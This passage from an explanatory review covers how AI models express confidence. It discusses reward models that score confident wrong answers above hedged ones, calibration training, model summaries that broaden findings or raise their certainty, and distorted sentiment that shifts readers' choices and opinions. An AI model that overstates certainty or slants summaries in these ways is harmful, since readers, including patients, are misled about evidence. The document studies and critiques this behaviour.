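The main early evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions in 2023. The models rarely expressed any level of confidence unless asked to. When prompted for reasoning or confidence, they used strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Answers with strengtheners were right more often than those with hedges (53% versus 32%), but nearly half of them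 were wrong.

Base models, which had only been through pretraining, used more hedges than strengtheners, while models trained on human ratings did the reverse. The team then gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, paired with answers that opened in different ways. They also asked 25 people whether they would rely on answers with these openings or look them up later.

| Opening | People who would rely on it | Average reward score |
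|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 86% | 4.03 |
| Strengthened ("I'm certain it's...") | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | 10% | −1.86 |

The share of people who would rely on an answer varied widely with its opening phrase. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 20% for "It is possible it's", 44% for "I think it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I'm very confident it's". With 25 people, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. People saw only the opening and knew little about the capitals, so the phrase was almost their only clue.

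The reward model scored plain statements highest by a wide margin, well above those with strengtheners such as "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in the human comparisons used to train it. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters were therefore biased against hedges but not in favour of strengtheners. But readers trusted plain statements almost as much as strengthened ones, so a model that only drops its hedges will still sound sure.

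The differences in the human data are small and may not reflect only a preference for unhedged wording. Hedged answers in the study were wrong more often, so raters who preferred unhedged texts may sometimes have been choosing the more accurate answer. To separate these two explanations, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only the hedge.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested and four newer ones. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to right and wrong answers. A good reward model should rank direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers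 by 22.6% on average. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn that admitting doubt lowers its score, even when the doubt is justified.

Fein and colleagues also found a fairly simple repair. They compared the reward models' internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before the models scored an answer. Afterwards, the models tended to score direct wording higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong. The same technique didn't work well for sycophancy, which seems hard to separate from other features of an answer. The experiments used one hedge, placed at the start of short answers, so the result might not apply to a "may" in the middle of a paragraph about a trial.

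Raters sometimes prefer answers with more hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated answers about pictures. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. This may partly reflect the task, since words like "suggests" are common when describing what a picture implies. Still, it shows that ratings can push a model toward more hedging as well as less. More hedging is not necessarily better, because a judge that rewards "likely" everywhere teaches a model to use it whether or not there is any doubt.

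### Rewarding an honest number

Better scoring during training might help fix the problem if scoring helps cause it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each answer earned 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, minus the squared difference between those points and the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

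A short calculation shows why honesty gives the highest reward. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The expected reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance of being right, and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model does best by stating p. If p is 60%, the model earns an average of 0.36 points by stating 60%, 0.20 by stating 100% and 0.27 by stating 30%. A model that states p earns p² points on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

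If the reward included only the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues show that adding a point for a right answer prevents this.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows. At a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and silence earns nothing. This is the earlier penalty scheme with every score multiplied by 1 − t. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold up to q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's total over all thresholds is yq − q²/2. Doubling this gives 2yq − q², which is the RLCR reward. Training a model to state its confidence honestly is therefore equivalent to testing it under every possible penalty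 at once.

In the first tests of RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training for correct answers left a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR reduced it to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

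Later work found that a model's confidence can be well calibrated on average without reliably showing which answers are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

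Their explanation is that the model rarely states low confidence. Before this training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens outputs that the model produces, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with the same type of reward. Over 437 training steps, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers had done little to tune the method, so they treat this result as a sign of difficulty rather than proof that the method fails.

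### Fine-tuning and simulated listeners

Fine-tuning avoids the problem by training the model on examples that contain the right confidence numbers. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state confidence that matched how often it was right on each kind of question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fine-tuning reduced the calibration error to 0.031 on the kind of question used in training. Reinforcement learning had failed to change the same starting model.

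Wang, Luo and colleagues fine-tune a model to prepare it for reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each question 50 times and record how often it is right. The target confidence for each response is halfway between that success rate and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model is right 30 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 60%, matching the success rate, and they also teach the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

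The team then balances the examples so that the model sees low, middle and high numbers equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes. On 16 sets of questions, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods the team tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

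*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state confidence based on how often its answers agreed when it was asked the same question repeatedly. The preregistered version failed. The researchers got the method to work only with a change they made after seeing the results, so the revised version needs a new test.

All of these methods train a numerical estimate of confidence, but some researchers have tried to train the wording. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2022 system by Mielke and colleagues in which a separate predictor estimates how likely the chatbot is to be right. The system converts the estimate into a signal for low, medium or high certainty, and the chatbot words its answer with that level of certainty. Because the estimate is separate from the prose, developers can check each one.

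Another approach is to train against a simulated listener. Damani and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which one model, the speaker, answers a question and another, the listener, infers how confident the speaker is. The speaker's reward depends on that inference, which encourages it to sound convincing when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. This is closer to what users need, because it rewards the impression made by the whole answer. But the listener is also a model, and training can exploit its quirks. No single listener can represent every reader either, because people disagree about what hedges mean. In work cited by Ulmer and colleagues, interpretations of "possible" ranged from 17% to 89%.

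### Beyond short factual questions

Even for short answers, calibration transfers only partly to new subjects. When Damani and colleagues tested their model on six sets of questions unlike those it had trained on, its calibration error was 0.21, meaning its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. That was still much better than the ordinarily trained model's 0.46. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A version first fine-tuned on examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated after training on mathematics, but it was less accurate on other subjects (43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning).

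The rewards are also harder to apply to longer answers, because they need an answer key and assign one mark and one confidence to the whole response. A biography may contain forty claims, some solid and some doubtful. In their basic framework, Kalai and colleagues count a response with any false statement as an error, so a biography with one wrong date is treated the same as one with ten. They acknowledge that counting degrees of error would be natural in such cases. Scoring each claim separately would require a model to express forty levels of confidence in prose that people still want to read.

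The confidence score may also have no effect on how the answer is worded. In RLCR, the model writes its confidence in a separate field after its answer, and the reward doesn't stop it from writing "this drug prevents the illness" in the answer and 0.6 in the field. If a chatbot hid the field, its users would see only the confident sentence. Developers could show the number or train the model to match its wording to it, but matching the wording requires hedges with stable meanings, which Liu and Cohan did not find.

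Disputes over values, such as the doctors' disagreement about the daily pill, have no answer key. If trainers mark one side correct, the model will learn to sound sure about a question of values. If they mark every verdict wrong, it will learn to state low confidence, which readers may mistake for a lack of evidence.

Finally, these rewards don't detect misleading emphasis. A marker who checked the three answers about the invented trial would mark all of them right, and a model that stated 100% confidence in any one of them would earn the full reward. The rewards wouldn't favor the answer that gave the reader a more accurate picture. A simulated listener could help if trainers asked it what it believed about the drug after each answer and rewarded the speaker for the accuracy of those beliefs.

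## How summaries broaden claims and change emphasis

Much of what chatbots write is a summary of something else, such as a study, a news story or a page of search results. Qualifications are easy to leave out because a sentence still makes sense without them, so the claims in a summary can be broader than those in the source. The tone and order can also change.

### The invented trial, shortened line by line

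The first row of this table reports the main result of the invented trial in full. Each later row makes one more plausible cut.

| Sentence | What has gone |
|---|---|
| "In a one-year trial of 1,000 adults aged 40 to 60, 10 of 500 people on the drug and 20 of 500 on placebo fell ill (risk ratio 0.50, 95% interval 0.24 to 1.06)." | Nothing |
| "In a one-year trial of 1,000 adults aged 40 to 60, people on the drug fell ill half as often as people on placebo." | The counts and the interval |
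| "In a trial of 1,000 adults aged 40 to 60, people on the drug fell ill half as often." | The time limit |
| "People who took the drug fell ill half as often." | The sample |
| "People who take the drug fall ill half as often." | The past tense |
| "The drug halves the risk of illness." | Any mention of people |
| "Adults should consider taking the drug." | The result itself |

Each of these edits looks harmless on its own, but the first does the most damage. It removes the interval, which showed the trial's main uncertainty, whether the drug works at all. The sentence is still true after that edit, and it stays true until the tense changes. "People who take the drug" covers anyone who takes it, and one trial with 30 cases of illness can't support such a broad claim.

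"The drug halves the risk" is a generic, a present-tense generalisation that doesn't specify how many people it covers. Readers have to decide whether it applies to some people, most people or everyone. The recommendation goes further, because it takes a side in the doctors' dispute about whether the benefit justifies a daily pill.

### How often models broaden claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The researchers classed a text as broad if its conclusions contained at least one of these:

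- **A generic.** One abstract reported that patients given aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than patients given enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing them.
- **The present tense.** In one study, drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of early heartbeat. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
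- **A recommendation.** One abstract mentioned implications for government communicators. Claude 2 wrote that they "should consider" more formal designs.

Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them with similar results.

To compare the models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

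The paper's phrase for this, "nearly five times more likely", is easy to misread. Odds are the number of broad summaries divided by the number of restricted ones. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio looks much larger than the ratio of the shares. If 40 of every 100 expert summaries were broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 76 of every 100 model summaries were broad, slightly less than twice as many.

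The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage. Experts writing for other doctors have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out Claude, whose summaries stayed closest to the source in the rest of the study.

Differences between models were large. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. This table shows how many of the summaries did, for the models that received all three versions of the request:

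| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude models did not overgeneralise, because their summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave 40 broad summaries where the abstracts had 20. ChatGPT-4.5 gave 41, and the paper counts it among the models that overgeneralise. The two results are practically the same, and they fell on either side of a significance threshold. (This is the mistake that "no statistically significant difference" invites in the invented trial.)

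The accuracy request backfired in every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, adding "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a broad conclusion by 90%, although the interval is wide, from 11% to 226%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people told not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The result matters even without an explanation, because a user who asks for accuracy may well trust the summary more.

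These figures measure how far a summary departs from its source. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claim was warranted, and sometimes it will be. For example, many trials support the generic "Statins reduce cardiovascular events." Scientists also use generics freely. By subtraction, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals already contained a broad conclusion.

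The coding also counts trivial changes alongside serious ones. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity, where the abstract had "was associated", but few readers would understand the finding differently. Llama 3.3 made a more serious change in its summary of a diabetes trial. The abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin, with no effect on body mass index. The summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. It omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

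However, the coding does not detect the most harmful omission in the invented trial example, which was the interval. It would count "People on the drug fell ill half as often" as properly restricted with or without the interval, because the sentence is in the past tense and about a particular group.

### Tests of newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee last tested models in March 2025, and developers have replaced those models several times since. Newer studies have mostly measured how certain a claim sounds before and after a model rewrites it, which is a slightly different question.

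Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave models 397 single-sentence research findings to paraphrase or to rewrite as if for *The New York Times*. They also gave them 800 sentences from radiology reports to paraphrase or to put in plain language for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its choices matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did. (People did not agree with each other very well, so there is no precise standard to match.)

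In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A small model's paraphrase dropped the "possible" and attributed the enlargement to the disease.

These are the results for the largest models from three companies. The "less certain" figures come from subtracting the increases from all changes.

| Model | News rewrite: more certain | News rewrite: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
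|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models raised the stated certainty of radiology findings much more often than they lowered it. In the news task, however, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards inflating certainty, which fits most of the models they tested but not GPT-5.4. Readers of its news rewrites may be more likely to underrate a finding than to overrate it.

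Tests on whole documents are closer to what people ask chatbots to do. Five smaller models, given 500 academic abstracts and tasks that included summarising, changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. They raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat this as early evidence because they had not yet checked the judge they used for whole documents against human readers.

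When the researchers applied the same judge to news articles that journalists had written about the findings, it detected a change in certainty in 23.9%, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models in the main test. The journalists had more context and weren't following the same instructions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that copying the habits of science journalism doesn't fully explain the models' changes.

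The changes can build up when AI rewrites a text more than once, as when someone asks a chatbot to shorten a summary from another tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With research findings, nearly all of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Better instructions helped somewhat. Belem and colleagues first told the models to preserve the meaning, then also to avoid unsupported content, and finally to keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of news rewrites that changed the level of certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from overstating certainty more often than they understated it. Even then, a reader had roughly a 40% chance of getting a sentence whose certainty had changed.

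Unlike the accuracy request in the earlier study, these instructions did not backfire. The two studies' findings also differ on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that the equivalent setting produced more changes in certainty, mostly toward greater certainty. Both results may be right, since scope and certainty are different properties, but a user can't rely on temperature to fix a summary.

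It is still unclear why models make claims sound more certain. They may strengthen claims they would endorse anyway, but Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between the models' own assessments of each finding and the changes they made to it. Another possible cause is training on human ratings, which tend to be lower for hedged answers, but nobody has tested this explanation on rewriting.

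Models also add claims that the source doesn't contain. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts forbade any information that wasn't in the trial record. One annotator scored 51 trial-summary pairs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). In this small sample, the summaries did worst at avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next worst at reporting numbers accurately, at 2.29. They averaged 2.71 for balanced reporting of good and bad results. Williams interprets the 2.71 as a tendency to favour good news, but it is close to the maximum.

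### How readers take a generic

Broad wording misleads only if it changes what readers believe. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, 50 times each.

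Each of the 18 conclusions had three versions. One was a bare generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), one was in the past tense, and one was hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw only one version of each conclusion and rated, from 1 to 5, how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it or read more.

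| Change from the bare generic | How widely it applies | How credible it is | How likely they are to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

(These averages adjust for differences between the groups, and they include the chatbots' ratings.)

Readers took generics to apply more widely than the past tense but found them slightly less credible, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that generics would score highest on everything. This makes sense if readers judge how broad a claim is separately from how likely it is to hold up. A claim about statins in general can be wrong in many more ways than a claim about what statins did in one study. A claim with "might" is also weaker than a generic, but it can sound as though the researchers found very little. One participant objected to such a conclusion, saying it "doesn't need any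 study at all to say that".

The past tense raised credibility by only a twentieth of a point, so it is safer to conclude just that it does not reduce credibility. If a summary of the invented trial said that the drug "halved" the risk, fewer readers might apply the result to everyone, and the summary would be no less believable. The summary would still need to include the interval.

Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are ambiguous. Someone who rates a generic as applying to "all people" may be describing what the sentence means, not what they believe. The study therefore shows that generics sound broader, but only suggests that they leave people with broader beliefs.

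Readers' expertise mattered about as much as the wording. Biomedical researchers rated the breadth of generics about half a point lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated it about a third of a point lower. A researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than laypeople understand. The chatbots rated generics higher than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were a quarter of a point higher on breadth and a full point higher on credibility.

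The human participants and the models also chose the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized result for a treatment. Among the people, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often saying that it was clear and direct. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. ChatGPT-5 may behave differently when it summarizes a real abstract, but its preference in this survey matches the pattern in the earlier summaries.

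### Changes in tone and order

A summary can keep the scope of every claim and still leave a different impression than the original. The goal-driven summaries of insurance plans in Giannouris and colleagues' experiment did this, but it also happens in summaries written without such a goal.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. A summary counted as having changed the sentiment if its label differed from its source's.

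The team tested whether summaries gave too much weight to the opening of a text by splitting each source into thirds and measuring how similar the summary was to each third. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A summary counted as over-weighting the opening if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

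In the final version of the paper, summaries changed the sentiment in 26.42% of cases and over-weighted the opening in 10.12%. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reported 21.86% and 5.94%, and both sets of figures are still in circulation. The figures rose because the team added two models at a reviewer's request. Qwen3-4B changed the sentiment of 46% of the interviews, and Gemma 3 27B changed 42%. None of the original four, which included GPT-3.5 and small Llama models, changed more than 27%.

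Some of the sentiment changes are probably labelling errors, so 26% is likely an overestimate. GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a source and its summary were independent, about 15% of unchanged pairs would look changed. Its errors on the two texts probably overlap, which would lower that figure.

The measure of order depends on a judgment about what a summary is for. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that they had chosen interviews because every part of an interview is equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the peer review, replied that if this were true there would be no point in summarising. If an interview's most important statement comes early, a good summary should resemble the opening. The measure makes more sense for reviews that begin with praise and end with a complaint.

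Alessa and colleagues then tested whether a changed tone affects decisions. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals.

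The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded shares of 84% and 52%. The relative increase is 60%. The baseline is also hard to interpret because, according to ScienceBlog's *chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, participants were choosing between two manufacturers' products, and 52% is close to what random choice between two options would give. The summaries raised the amount people said they would pay by only 4.5%.

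The experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the earlier version's figures, each of the four models did this in about 4% of its review summaries. The models far more often turned a positive review neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can change a choice, but not that AI summaries in general make people buy more.

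UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, nevertheless opened with the statement that customers "are 32% more likely to buy a product" after reading a chatbot's summary. Its human writers left out the 70 participants and the fact that the summaries were selected, and they changed the past tense to the present.

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to reduce the distortions. The simplest told the model to be an unbiased summariser and not to change the sentiment. Another summarised the beginning, middle and end separately and gave each a third of the final length. A third made the model less likely to pick negative words. That might help with interviews, where summaries sometimes turned neutral texts negative, but it seems a poor choice for product reviews, where it could remove complaints that buyers need to see. UC San Diego reports that some methods helped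 particular models with particular tasks, but none worked in every case and some made other problems worse.

Changes in tone can be improvements. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that, overall, news summaries were less politically slanted and less negative than the original articles. But summaries of neutral articles sometimes acquired a slant, usually the outlet's own. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. For left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. The slant also varied by topic. Among neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% received left-leaning summaries and 3% received right-leaning ones.

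The effect of a summary depends on what the reader would otherwise have read. A summary will often be milder than a partisan article, but it has a small risk of adding a slant that the journalist had avoided in a neutral one.

### Effects on opinions

Buying a radio is a fairly simple choice. Two larger experiments tested whether AI summaries change opinions on public questions.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either the benefits or the harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than those of people who saw none. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no such difference to intentions or policy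 support. Readers also found summaries that emphasised harms to health more useful.

This is good evidence that emphasis in a search summary influences people. But the control group had no summary, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is worse than a human writer. A journalist's paragraph with the same slant, in the same place, might have had the same effect. The experiment also didn't measure how often ordinary search summaries are slanted, because the researchers chose the slant.

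In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries with human writing. According to the press release *AI biases can influence people’s perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read summaries of two events from American history, written by either GPT-4o or Wikipedia's editors. The events were the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a 1968 student campaign for greater representation of ethnic minorities in universities, which led to the first departments of Ethnic Studies. The researchers studied both slants they had asked GPT-4o to adopt and "latent" ones that appeared without being requested.

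Even the latent biases influenced readers' opinions. Karell, the senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that this happened even though the information was accurate and nobody had prompted the tool to persuade. False statements therefore can't explain the difference, so the remaining explanations are the choice of facts, their order and the wording. Karell calls the effects modest but says they could build up in someone who often asks chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but an experiment based on a single reading can't test it.

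The comparison with Wikipedia shows that two accurate accounts of a strike can lead readers to different opinions about it. But it can't show which account misled them, because Wikipedia's editors also chose what to include and what to put first, and opinions about a strike depend partly on values. The researchers could have checked whether one summary gave readers a more accurate understanding than the other by also asking factual questions, such as how long the strike lasted or what the students demanded.

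## How readers interpret words and numbers for probability

A summary that keeps every hedge from its source can still mislead, because readers interpret those hedges differently. Numbers reduce these differences, but the same treatment can look powerful or nearly useless depending on which correct number an answer gives.

### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA sat on the board that had agreed to this wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recounts that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about a 20% to an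 80% chance of an attack.

Kent proposed fixing the meaning of "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" at 75%, give or take 12. Analysts would use "possible" only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted, and one complained that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. A CIA survey that Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about what "probable" and its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

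Many organisations have since adopted scales like Kent's, but the scales differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66% to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60% to 90% at NATO.

Readers don't necessarily adopt the official meaning either. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors intended in each. Some people saw only the words, some could also open a table of official meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. The table below combines the first two groups under "words only".

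| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Participants' estimates varied widely around the medians. For example, a quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. In general, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

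The result for "very unlikely" may be exaggerated, because three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not". In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would "not continue to become more frequent". Readers who misread the double negative would have given a high number.

A later study supports the broader pattern. According to Fordham University, Budescu and researchers in 24 countries tested more than 11,000 people in 17 languages, and most took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Putting numbers beside the most extreme terms doubled the share of answers that matched the official meaning.

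Numbers help readers interpret probability words most when they appear beside the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, people's ranges overlapped with the official ranges by 32% when they saw only words and by 66% when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A pop-up explanation or a link to a table helped much less. Wintle and colleagues note that in an earlier survey, people opened a linked table only about one time in eight. So defining "likely" on a chatbot's help page would probably change few readers' interpretations.

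### Why the same word changes meaning

Much of the variation in how readers interpret a probability word is between people, and each person may use the word fairly consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

Context also matters, partly because people consider how common an event usually is. Readers might take a "rare" railway delay to mean one train in 20, but a "rare" allergic reaction to mean one patient in several thousand. According to Wintle and colleagues, interpretations also depend on how severe or memorable the outcome is, so people can read the same phrase as a different probability for infection than for death.

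A vague description of the event adds to the problem. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. One reader may think of an ordinary hot night and another of a record-breaking one, so they estimate the chances of different events. In the invented trial, "likely to prevent serious illness" would be just as vague unless the answer explained what counts as serious.

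*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials that compared words with numbers for describing the risk of side effects in written information for patients. Common verbal terms led people to overestimate the risk. A chatbot that calls a side effect "rare" to reassure a patient may therefore cause more worry than one that gives the figure.

### How LLMs use the same words

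LLMs usually rank phrases such as "likely" and "unlikely" in much the same order of probability as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 Americans and ten models to interpret 14 phrases in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today." Participants and models had to estimate how likely Sonia thought rain was, regardless of their own beliefs. Seven of the ten models agreed with the typical human answers better than individual people did on average. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so a model may match how readers interpret a phrase on average without reflecting how much they disagree.

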